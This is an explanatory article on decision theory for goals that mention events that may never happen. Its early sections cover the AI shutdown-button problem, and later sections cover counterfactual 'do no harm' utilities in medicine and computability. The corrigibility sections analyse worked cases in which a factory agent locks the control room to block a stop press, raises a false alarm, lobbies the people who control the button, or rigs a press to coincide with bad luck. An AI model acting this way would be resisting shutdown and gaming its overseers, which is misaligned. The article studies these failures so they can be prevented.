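# Utility functions that refer to events that may never occur

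## How a goal can depend on something that never happens

Decision theory represents an agent's goal by a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome. The agent does not know which outcome will occur, so it weights each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and takes the option with the highest average. Some goals mention an event that may never happen, such as a stop command that nobody gives, a treatment that the doctor did not choose, or a question that nobody asks. Such a goal may cause no difficulty, or it may leave the agent with no number to maximise, depending on how the goal refers to the event and what keeps the event from happening.

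AI safety researchers encountered the problem while designing off switches, and statisticians encountered it while defining what it means for a treatment to harm a patient. In both fields, the evidence is mostly mathematical arguments and small worked models.

### A factory with a stop button

An agent runs a factory for one day. In the morning it either starts the production line at once or first locks the control room, which takes a few minutes. At noon the manager presses the stop button in the control room or leaves it alone. In the afternoon the agent keeps the line running or shuts it down safely. This order of action, observation and second action follows the model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on agents that accept correction from their programmers.

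A history is a complete record of the agent's actions and observations. The factory day has eight possible histories. An event is a set of histories. The event "the manager presses the button" contains four, including two in which the manager gets past the lock. A policy specifies what the agent does after each partial history. For example, one policy is to start at once, shut down after a press, and otherwise keep running.

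The designer writes the utility function in two parts. If the manager does not press, utility u counts the goods made by evening, which is 100 after a prompt start, 98 after the delay for the lock, and fewer if the agent stops the line in the afternoon. If the manager presses, utility v gives 60 for a safe shutdown and 0 for anything else. Every history falls under exactly one of these cases, so the function gives each one a number.

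The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability on the supposition that the agent takes the act. If the agent puts the chance of a press at 0.1 with the control room open and at zero with the door locked, a prompt start is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 and locking the door is worth 98, so the agent locks the door. Every quantity in this calculation is defined, but the designer plainly did not want the agent to lock the door.

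### When the unrealised histories matter

The designer assigned a utility of 60 to the history in which the agent locks the door, the manager presses anyway, and the agent shuts down. Any other finite utility, such as zero or a million, would still leave the expected utility of locking the door at 98, because this history has a probability of zero and so adds nothing to the sum.

Work on reward learning, where a program infers a goal from behaviour or feedback, contains a general version of this point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats rewards that attach to single steps from one state to the next. Its proofs use a "mask", which changes rewards only on steps that the agent can never reach and so leaves the total reward of every possible run unchanged. The history must have probability zero under every option that the agent compares.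 For example, if the chance of a press after a prompt start is 0.1, giving a million points for a shutdown after a prompt start would add 100,000 to the value of starting promptly.

Trouble starts when the utility of histories that do happen is computed from histories that do not. One proposed cure for the locked door works in exactly this way. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested adding a correction to the utility function so that the agent gains nothing by making an event more or less likely. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, a history with a press receives

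v − (average of v, given a press) + (average of u, given no press),

with both averages taken for the agent's actual first action. After a prompt start and a safe shutdown this comes to 60 − 60 + 100 = 100. The agent now expects 100 whether or not the manager presses, and the lock, at 98, is a waste of time. If the manager does press, shutting down still beats carrying on by 60 points, so the agent obeys.

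Now suppose the manager has firmly decided that the press will come at noon, and the agent knows this. Every history that can still happen contains a press, and the utility of each one includes the average output of days without a press. Those days have probability zero, so calculating the average means dividing zero by zero. In the locked-door case, the average of v given a press is also undefined, but this is harmless because the formula uses that average only in histories that have probability zero.

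### Switches, comparisons and hypothetical judgements

The factory goal is to pursue v if the manager presses the button and u otherwise. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the general definition. A reward is conditional on a set of events if, in every complete history where one of the events definitely happened, the reward equals the one assigned to that event. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains why a designer would put the condition in the goal itself. If the programmers instead add a shutdown routine to an agent whose goal mentions only output, and the agent can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to delete the routine. It would have a reason to keep the routine if shutting down after a press were part of its goal.

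A designer who writes "after a press, shut down" has in mind a ranking of the histories that contain a press. A utility function also ranks those histories against the ones without a press. Adding 40 to v doesn't affect what the agent does after a press, but it may greatly change what the agent does before one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates the distinction with his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but would rather drop it once told to. He argues that some theorems about agents resisting shutdown describe only the unconditional preference. He adds that a request to stop is also evidence that carrying on will end badly, so an agent that hears it may welcome the shutdown. The objection has force for an agent that cares about bad endings. The factory agent's u counts only goods, so a warning gives it a reason to stop only if the danger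 threatens output.

In a comparison, utility depends on what would have happened under another choice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a physician choosing between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, and the physician observes only one of them. An ordinary utility function depends on the treatment and the observed outcome. A counterfactual utility depends on both potential outcomes, so it can express the rule "do no harm", under which a death the drug caused counts for more than a death it would have prevented. If two patients take the drug and die, but only one would have lived without it, their utilities differ even though their treatments and observed outcomes are the same. A comparison always refers to something that didn't happen,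 because no patient receives both treatments, whereas a stop button may actually be used.

Finally, a goal may depend on a hypothetical judgement, such as "make whatever the owner would say to make if asked." Suppose the factory's owner is travelling and nobody asks. A goal that switched on only when the owner answered would have no effect, but this one is meant to apply all day, and every value it assigns depends on what the owner would have said. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar goal. Their robot hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks, and its reward depends on whether a guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards. In their model the answer follows at once, because a check gives a wristband to every adult and to no one else. No such rule determines what the owner would say, so the designer has to specify what would count as getting the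 owner's opinion right.

### Four senses of "will not happen"

People say of very different events that they will not happen, and a goal that copes with one kind may fail on another.

| Sense | Example in the factory |
|---|---|
| False as it turns out | The agent gives a press probability 0.1, and the manager happens not to press. |
| Null in the agent's beliefs | The agent gives a press probability zero, rightly or wrongly. |
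| Out of reach of every policy | Workmen removed the button overnight, so no choice of the agent's can lead to a press. |
| Logically impossible | The manager both presses and does not press at noon. |

If an event merely fails to occur, the agent's earlier expected utility calculation is still sound, because the agent had given the event some probability.

Whether an event is null depends on the agent's beliefs, so a null event can still occur if those beliefs are wrong. Some theorists therefore take null events into account. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, introduces "implausible" events, which have zero prior probability but which the agent still regards as possible. In his theory, they can sometimes influence a choice made in advance. Null events can also be common. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs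 a car factory and predicts its surroundings perfectly. The agent routinely becomes certain that a press will come at the next step, which makes "no press at the next step" null. An agent that predicts better will rule out more events in this way.

An event can be null under an agent's plan and still be within reach of another policy. Once the agent decides to lock the control room, a button press is null under its plan, but a different policy would have left the press possible. An event can also go out of reach over time. If the button works only at noon, a press is within reach at dawn, but by one o'clock no policy can produce one.

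Logical impossibility is the hardest sense to reason about, and reasoning from an impossible supposition is usually called "counterpossible" reasoning. Interventions help with the milder senses. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes how to intervene on an agent's own action by cutting the links between the action and its causes in a causal model, setting the action directly, and working out the consequences. The same operation can set the factory's button to "pressed" even if the agent is certain that nobody will touch it, but it cannot set the button to both "pressed" and "not pressed". Limited reasoners complicate this, because they may give positive probability to a false claim of arithmetic until they have done the sum.

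### Attainable events

Two definitions make "can still happen" precise. After a given partial history, an event is weakly attainable if at least one policy gives it positive probability from there on, and strongly attainable if every policy does.

When the lock is available, a press is weakly attainable in the morning because a prompt start leaves a 0.1 chance of one. It is not strongly attainable, because using the lock reduces that chance to zero. This difference affects what a designer can safely write into a utility function. An average over the histories in which an event happens is defined under a policy only if that policy gives the event positive probability. Strong attainability guarantees that the average is defined under every policy, while weak attainability guarantees this only for some policy, which the agent might not choose.

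The literature has no single word for either property. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* uses the terms "reachable" for transitions and "possible" for trajectories. For one of their constructions, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the probabilities of two substitute events to have a non-zero sum on every history, which is close to strong attainability for the pair. Their better-known term, "unriggable", describes an event whose probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This is a separate property, since an unriggable event can have probability zero.

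### Three tests for a repair

A repair replaces the designer's goal with another one that avoids the missing numbers or the unwanted motives. The standard of comparison is the original specification, the goal as the designer first stated it. A repair should pass three tests:

1. It yields a number for every action available to the agent.
2. It agrees with the original specification wherever that was already clear.
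3. It gives the agent no new motive to bring about or prevent the event.

The test of having a number for every action is easy to pass, because the designer can assign zero whenever an average has no value. This gives the agent something to maximise, but the other two tests are needed to judge whether it will act sensibly.

Agreement with the original specification corresponds to two demands that Soares and colleagues make of a shutdown button: the agent should shut down after a press and pursue its normal goal otherwise. A repaired goal can fail to meet these demands even when its mathematics has no visible fault. Suppose the designer replaces "the manager presses" with "the manager would have pressed if the agent had started the line at once". If the manager presses the real button on a day when the substitute condition is false, an agent with the repaired goal will carry on. Armstrong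 and O'Rourke acknowledge that their own method has this gap, since a reward conditional on the substitute event is not, in general, conditional on the original one.

Armstrong's correction has a subtler failure of the same kind. Suppose v also penalises machines that keep running after the stop button is pressed. Under the plain switch, the agent would give up some output to build machines that halt. Under the correction, a worse result after a press lowers both v and the average of v that the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent would not accept even the smallest loss of normal utility to ensure that its machines halt.

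In the factory example, the agent prefers locking the door to starting promptly whenever v assigns less than 80 to a safe shutdown. If it can also raise a false alarm that makes the manager certain to press the button, it prefers the alarm whenever v assigns more than 100. Between those values, it has no motive to do either. If locking the door reduces output by half a unit instead of two, the lower limit rises to 95, and the safe range narrows to between 95 and 100.

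Holtman's simulations show the same balance over a longer run. His agent earns 2 for each petrol car it makes before the button is pressed and −2 for each one it makes afterwards, and it can divert a tenth of its production into lobbying the people who control the button. When an electric car made after the press earned 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. At exactly 2, it did not lobby.

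Thornley asks for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The word "new" in the test allows for this case. If the original goal already gave the agent a reason to summon help, a repair that preserves that reason doesn't add a new one.

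Even when the averages are equal, an agent can gain by making the button press coincide with bad luck, though it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely as such. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Under Armstrong's correction, an agent that simply watches the toss expects 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every history without a press, so the average given no press is 10, and the correction credits the agent with 10 after a press as well. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm.

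## Whether it is coherent to care about outcomes that did not occur

Armstrong's correction and the rule "do no harm" both make the value of what happens depend on something that did not happen. Some economists and statisticians object to this dependence, regardless of the motives it gives the agent, because they think a rational agent values only what happens.

*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) traces the objection to caring about outcomes that did not occur to a 1952 argument by the economist Paul Samuelson. Because a coin cannot land both heads and tails, Samuelson saw no reason why a choice between two prizes for heads should depend on the prizes for tails. The philosopher John Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

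In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) recast the objection as one of incoherence. They imagine an agent that dislikes uncertainty and takes 10% off the value of any gamble. One lottery pays $100 with probability 0.6. Another pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives a ticket with a 0.2 chance of $100, so the overall probability is also 0.6. If $100 is worth 1, the agent values the first lottery at 0.54 and the second at 0.531, because it applies the deduction to the ticket and again to the whole lottery. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this preference violates the axioms of classical decision theory, though they do not call it wrong. They add that for any rule that violates these axioms, one should be able to construct a case in which it gives absurd advice.

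### The classical axioms on a larger space

These axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. They concern an agent that ranks prospects, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
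- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same prospect C in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when it ranks prospects by their average utility under some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

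In the classical theory, an outcome is whatever happens. Koch and colleagues expand the definition so that an outcome includes the decision, the result that every available decision would have had, and the patient's observed characteristics. A death that the drug caused and one that would have happened anyway are then different outcomes, and an agent may value them differently without breaking any axiom. A counterfactual utility is an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility on this larger space of outcomes, and they describe their theorem as an immediate application of the classical one.

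The proof is simple, but completeness requires the physician to rank prospects that no physician could ever bring about, such as a policy that gives the drug only to those it would save. Koch and colleagues need these comparisons because choices within a single population reveal too little about the physician's utilities. For example, suppose we add a thousand points to the utility of both treatments for every patient who would survive under either one. The physician would still make the same choices between treatments, so nobody could detect the addition by observing them.

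### Russian roulette and cash bail

A preference can be consistent without being sensible, and Gelman and Mikhaeil's main example is about whether a preference is sensible. A player must fire one of two guns, the usual one, which leaves a 5/6 chance of survival, or a safer one, which leaves 6/7. Whether one gun would kill is independent of whether the other would. The player follows a version of "do no harm" that favours the usual gun. It gives full credit for a life that only the usual gun would spare and half credit for a life that only the safer gun would spare.

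| Usual gun | Safer gun | Probability | Credit for choosing the usual gun | Credit for choosing the safer gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the usual gun is worth 5/42 on average, and choosing the safer gun is worth 3/42, which is 1/21 less. An agent following the rule therefore picks the deadlier gun.

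Koch and colleagues reply by applying the same numbers to a judge who must either release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may mean jail until the trial. The probability of the good outcome, no new arrest before the trial, is 5/6 after release and 6/7 under bail. If a person's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents an arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12% who would have had none after release. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes by coercion than to the harm it prevents, and so release people even though bail leads to fewer arrests. Koch and colleagues conclude that the choice of utility function depends on the setting, and that one that is absurd for guns may be suitable for a court.

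This answers the claim that the rule never makes sense. It is a weaker defence of counterfactual utility, because the reluctance to impose bail may have a simpler source. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or sit in jail, including people whose conduct it does not change. An ordinary utility function can subtract a fixed amount for that burden, and with these numbers any amount above 1/42 of the value of avoiding an arrest favours release. A cleaner example would need a judge who minds only the arrests that jail causes, not jail itself.

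Gelman and Mikhaeil consider an antidote to a deadly snakebite that fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition, and everyone must get the same antidote. The probabilities are the same as for the guns in roulette, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, whereas switching guns harms no identifiable person. Concern for people's control over their own lives could justify hesitating to switch antidotes. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe an intermediate case, in which a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 but could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed, as with the snakebite, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers who would be lost, so it may make sense to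 treat the loss as chance.

For outcomes that depend on chance, Gelman and Mikhaeil propose to work out each option's survival probability before applying the asymmetric rule. The safer gun then comes out ahead by ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. Koch and colleagues object that the original rule covers only lives and deaths, and that more than one formula extends it to probabilities. Write *y₀* for the result with the usual gun and *y₁* for the result with the safer one, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The formula

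½(1 − *y₀*)*y₁* − *y₀*(1 − *y₁*)

reproduces the advantage of the safer gun in all four rows of the table. With 5/6 and 6/7 in place of *y₀* and *y₁*, it gives −1/21 again. They also prove that in a choice between two options, under mild conditions, a rule of the proposed kind always gives the same advice as some ordinary utility, so the asymmetry disappears. Gelman and Mikhaeil want it to disappear in roulette. They mean to keep it for differences between people, which leaves the designer to decide how much of the variation in outcomes is chance and how much belongs to the person.

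### The irrelevance axiom and "do no harm"

A designer who doesn't want to count outcomes that did not occur can add a fifth axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Under this axiom, two prospects are equally good if everyone in both receives the same treatment, the patients have the same observed characteristics, and the results of that treatment have the same probabilities, whatever the other treatments would have done. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they can be represented by an ordinary utility function, which depends only on the decision, its actual result and the patient's characteristics.

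A physician who follows "do no harm" may choose differently in two towns with the same survival numbers. Each town has 100 patients, of whom 50 would live on the standard treatment and 60 on a new drug. In the first town, the drug saves ten people and kills nobody. In the second, it saves 30 and kills 20 who would have lived on the standard treatment. If the rule counts each life saved as 0.5 and each life taken as −1, the drug scores 5 in the first town and 15 − 20 = −5 in the second, so the physician uses it only in the first.

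No ordinary utility function gives this advice. Its inputs are the same in both towns, 60 survivors and 40 deaths, so it recommends the drug in both or in neither. Penalizing deaths on the drug more heavily does not help, because the penalty also applies to the 40 deaths in the first town, which would have happened anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been under a default action. It shows more generally that any definition of harm based only on actual outcomes fails to identify harmful actions in some scenarios.

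The factory's stop switch already satisfies the axiom because its value depends only on what the agent did and observed, so the designer loses nothing by imposing the axiom. For a physician, the axiom excludes more than unreachable outcomes from the goal. It also excludes the outcome of the standard treatment, which the physician could have given but didn't.

### Why the average usually cannot be estimated

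Suppose researchers ran a large randomised trial in each town. In both trials, half of the patients would survive on the standard treatment and 60% on the drug. No patient takes both treatments, so the data don't show how many of the survivors on one would have died on the other. A trial shows how common each result is under each treatment, but the average of a counterfactual utility usually also depends on how often each pair of results would occur in the same person.

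In the gun example, which gun the rule favours can depend on how the two guns' outcomes are correlated, even though the chances of survival stay fixed at 5/6 for the usual gun and 6/7 for the safer one. If the outcomes need not be independent, the share of players whom only the usual gun would spare can be anywhere from zero to 1/7. The share whom only the safer gun would spare is always 1/42 larger. If the rule gives half credit for sparing the second group, it favours the safer gun when the first share is below 1/42 and the usual gun when it is above.

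Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, contrast a definition of harm that rests on people's unmeasurable response types with one that needs only the results of experiments. Defenders of counterfactual utilities can calculate the worst case over every pairing of outcomes that fits the data and choose the treatment whose worst case is best. Koch and colleagues concede that this is conservative and may yield no recommendation, especially as the number of treatments grows. Extra assumptions narrow the range of possible pairings. For example, one might assume that people who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the other, but this is again a claim about two results that nobody can observe together.

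Additive utilities are the exception. An additive utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the decision and the result of just one treatment. Its average is the sum of the terms' averages, each of which a trial can estimate. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Koch and Imai that only additive utilities have averages that can be estimated whatever the population is like. They also identify the axiom that corresponds to additivity. It is weaker than the irrelevance axiom, and allows the agent to care how well the other treatments would have done, but not how the results of different treatments pair up within a person.

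With that concession, the utility can no longer express "do no harm" in the two towns, because the towns differ only in the pairing. With two treatments, an additive utility always leads to the same choices within a population as some ordinary utility, but with three or more it can express preferences that no ordinary utility can. Suppose treatment A always works, B works half the time, and the physician gives A credit only for patients whom a third treatment, C, would have failed. If C works for a quarter of patients, A is worth 3/4 and B is worth 1/2, so the physician prefers A. If C works for three quarters, A is worth only 1/4, so the physician prefers B. A trial of the three treatments would provide every number in this calculation.

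### Three treatments in a circle

A third treatment creates another difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example of latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
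| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

The physician compares treatments two at a time and switches if at least as many patients would gain as lose. Whatever the pairing, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the physician switches from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. Each switch meets the standard of avoiding harm, but the final treatment is worse than none by the same standard.

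Sawant and Stensrud attribute the problem to counting patients, which treats an escape from death and an escape from nausea as equal gains. They propose that the physician assign a utility to each outcome and compare averages, which cannot produce a cycle because averages are numbers. The ranking then depends on the utilities. One scale that respects the order of the outcomes puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that also respects it reverses the ranking.

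Koch and colleagues answer that the circle comes from how Sawant and Stensrud turn a counterfactual utility into a ranking of treatments. A menu-dependent ranking is based only on the treatments on offer, so a treatment's value in each pair depends on the other treatment in the pair. On the space of all potential outcomes, "strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are different items, so the three preferences do not contradict one another. A context-dependent ranking fixes the full list of treatments and gives each a single number, which may depend on the outcomes all the others would have produced. The same numbers are used for every choice, so the ranking is always transitive.

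Keeping preferences transitive here can make the ranking of two treatments depend on a third that the physician doesn't use. In the tuberculosis case, let a treatment's utility be the number of other treatments that would have left the patient worse off, and let the results be independent. Doing nothing then has an average utility of 40/36, strong antibiotics 36/36 and weak antibiotics 32/36, so doing nothing ranks first. But if weak antibiotics are taken off the list, strong antibiotics beat doing nothing by 7/12 to 5/12. A new antibiotic could also change the order of the existing ones.

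Koch and colleagues restate a result from economics about menu-dependent rankings. Such a ranking of pairs avoids cycles for every set of lotteries and every pairing only if the utility is an ordinary one plus a term that has the same value whichever option the agent picks. That term never affects a choice, so an agent that faces its options two at a time and wants a guarantee against cycles has to choose as if unrealised outcomes did not matter. The theorem about the larger space is correct, but it does not protect an agent that faces its options two at a time from a series of switches that ends in a treatment it likes less than the one it started with.

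### The Allais choices

Philosophers and economists know the same dispute from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, somebody draws one of 100 tickets, and a person chooses between lotteries L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
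| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function of money alone allows both preferences, because the last column is the same for both lotteries within each choice and so cancels. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. A common explanation is regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing L1 has given up a certain £2,400, whereas someone who wins nothing with L3 would probably have won nothing with L4 either.

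Koch and colleagues show that a utility function with a regret term can reproduce this pattern in a similar experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, provided the regret is strong enough and the lotteries are independent. They offer this as a description of how people choose, which is a weaker claim than saying people should choose this way.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preferences as rational. They start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. They let each of these ways include both what happens and what would have happened under various suppositions. "I gambled and won nothing, and the other option would certainly have paid" and "I gambled and won nothing, and the other option guaranteed nothing" are then different propositions,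 and an agent may rank the first below the second and still maximise desirability. The same method applies when a hospital tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets the only kidney. The outcome in which Bob gets it is better if Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way.

Broome's remedy is to include the regret or unfairness in the description of what happens. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this does not explain where the regret or unfairness comes from, and that unlimited freedom to redescribe outcomes would make any choice rational. They limit that freedom by deriving the new outcomes from counterfactual propositions and requiring preferences over all propositions to obey Jeffrey's axioms. Their second objection also applies to Koch and colleagues' theorem. Once the decision is part of the outcome, any ranking of a fixed list of decisions fits some utility function,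 so the axioms constrain the agent's preferences only when the agent also compares different populations or mixtures.

Koch and colleagues and Bradley and Stefánsson seem to disagree about expected utility, which the former extend and the latter reject as a requirement of rationality. Much of the difference comes from how they define it. For Bradley and Stefánsson, expected utility adds up what an act would bring in each state of the world. They prove that this works only if what would have happened doesn't matter once the agent knows what did happen, and is also probabilistically independent of what did happen. They find the independence condition implausible. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes. Anyone who opens one and finds it empty learns that the other would have held the prize, and a theory of rational belief should allow this inference. Koch and colleagues don't need the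 independence condition because they average over whole combinations of actual and unrealised results, as Bradley and Stefánsson do when they calculate desirability.

Desirability is undefined for a proposition with probability zero, but a counterfactual about that proposition can have positive probability and therefore a defined desirability. For example, someone who is certain they chose L1 gives probability zero to having chosen L2, but can still be sure that L2 would have paid £2,400.

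## Events that no finite observation can rule out

The factory's stop button works only at noon, so by one o'clock the agent knows whether the manager pressed it. Some goals have no such deadline. Suppose an agent runs forever and has the goal of pushing a button of its own at some time. If it pushes the button on day 500, it achieves the goal that day. But as long as it hasn't pushed the button, it may still do so tomorrow, so no finite number of days without a push shows that the goal has failed. After any finite record without a push, a later push and never pushing are both weakly attainable.

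A history is now an infinite sequence, with a 1 for each day the agent pushes and a 0 for each day it doesn't. If the agent never pushes, the history is all zeros.

### Computable and continuous utilities

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a utility function that equals 10 if an agent pushes a button on any day and −10 if it never does. The function is simple to state, but no program can compute it.

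A utility function is computable if some program can calculate its values to any accuracy. The program receives a margin of error and reads as much of the history as it needs, one symbol at a time. It then prints a number within that margin of the true value and stops. For Demski's function, the obvious program searches for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, so it never stops if the history is all zeros. A program that stopped after a million zeros and printed −10 would also print −10 for the history in which the agent first pushes on the next day, where the correct value is 10.

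A utility function is continuous if the distant future makes little difference to it. More exactly, for any history and any margin, there must be a day N such that all histories matching the first up to day N have utilities within that margin of its own. Demski's function fails this condition at the row of zeros. For every N, some history matches the row up to day N but has a push the next day, which makes it worth 20 more.

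Every computable utility is continuous, because a program that stops after reading N symbols gives the same answer for all histories that begin with those symbols. The converse is false, since a function that gives every history the same number is continuous even if no program can compute that number.

### Why every delay is an improvement

Under Demski's numbers, delaying the push does not change its utility, so pushing today is a best policy. Suppose instead that delaying increases utility, with a first push at step n worth n/(n + 1) and never pushing worth 0. The agent then gets 1/2 for pushing at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 99. Delaying the push from step n to step n + 1 adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which shrinks as n grows but is always positive.

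No policy is best, because every policy, including one that picks the day at random, has an expected utility below 1, and pushing on a late enough day would earn more. An agent that compares pushing now with pushing a day later always prefers to wait. Each delay would raise its utility if it then pushed as planned, but an agent that always delays never pushes and earns 0, the lowest utility available.

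Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use nearly the same example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with a reward of 1 − 1/t for a first push at step t. They point out that a best policy always exists if the utility is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Without continuity, a best policy may or may not exist. For example, an agent that gets 1 for never pushing and 0 for pushing has a discontinuous utility, but its best policy is never to push.

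The agent could settle for a plan that is nearly as good as possible, such as any plan worth at least 0.99. But from step 98 onwards, the plan "push at the next step" always qualifies, so an agent that chooses again at each step can keep choosing that plan and never push. The rule "push as soon as a push earns 0.99" avoids this by making the agent push at step 99. However, the designer has to pick the threshold, and some higher threshold would always have earned more.

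The case takes its name from the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about proof. Each step has its own agent, and all the agents want somebody to push the button. Each agent pushes unless it can prove that a later one will. If each trusts the next one's proofs, each concludes that a later agent will push, so nobody does.

### Learning from a finite number of trials

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a further limit on agents that have to learn how their surroundings work. It considers goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The agent can work out beforehand how many trials will be enough for it to probably find a nearly best policy only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the goal is met, as with "true for two steps".

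In one example, an agent has two actions. On each try, one leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Repeating the first action is certain to lead to the goal eventually, and repeating the second is certain to lead to the trap. If p is 0.001, a learner that makes 100 tries has less than a 10% chance of reaching either one, and until it does, it can only guess which action leads to the goal. The learner doesn't know p, and for any fixed number of tries there is a p small enough to leave it guessing. The same problem arises if the goal is to never enter the trap.

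*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves a weaker guarantee, that an algorithm can learn such goals in the limit. The method translates the goal into a long-run average of rewards that may depend on a finite memory of what the agent has done. This is compatible with the earlier result because learning in the limit sets no deadline for finding a nearly optimal policy.

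The stronger guarantee holds for continuous utilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. Continuity ensures that, after some step, nothing can change the utility by more than a chosen margin. They replace everything after that step with a fixed filler and solve the remaining finite problem. If the utility is also computable, a program can find the step. They add that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

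### Attaching utility to events

Demski thinks the trouble comes from asking for the utility of a complete history. He argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that a world is a complete physical description of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences give each world a number, and that a program can compute that number. On this view, "push the button at some time" is not a permissible goal. Demski replies that agents never evaluate complete worlds, only things they can think about, such as "I push tomorrow" or "there has been no push so far", and that they revise those evaluations as they learn more.

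His alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the version of Jeffrey's decision theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to put on an axiomatic footing. It starts from events, which the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". These events need not be sets of histories. A complete history would be an event so specific that nobody could add any detail to it, and the axioms assume that there are no such events. Each event has a probability P and, unless that probability is zero, a desirability V. If A and B cannot both happen, the numbers must satisfy

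V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

In the standard theory, this equation follows from the utilities of the histories in A and B. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, it is a condition on the agent's evaluations, which need not come from a utility function over histories.

To see how this helps with the button, suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pushing and probability 2^−(n+1) to first pushing at step n. The chances of a push at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to the other half. After n steps without a push, a later push has 2^−(n+1) of the original probability left and "never" still has 1/2. The chance of a later push is therefore

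2^−(n+1) / (1/2 + 2^−(n+1)) = 1/(2^n + 1).

With Demski's utilities of 10 and −10, the desirability of "no push so far" falls as the days pass.

| Steps without a push | Chance of a later push | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
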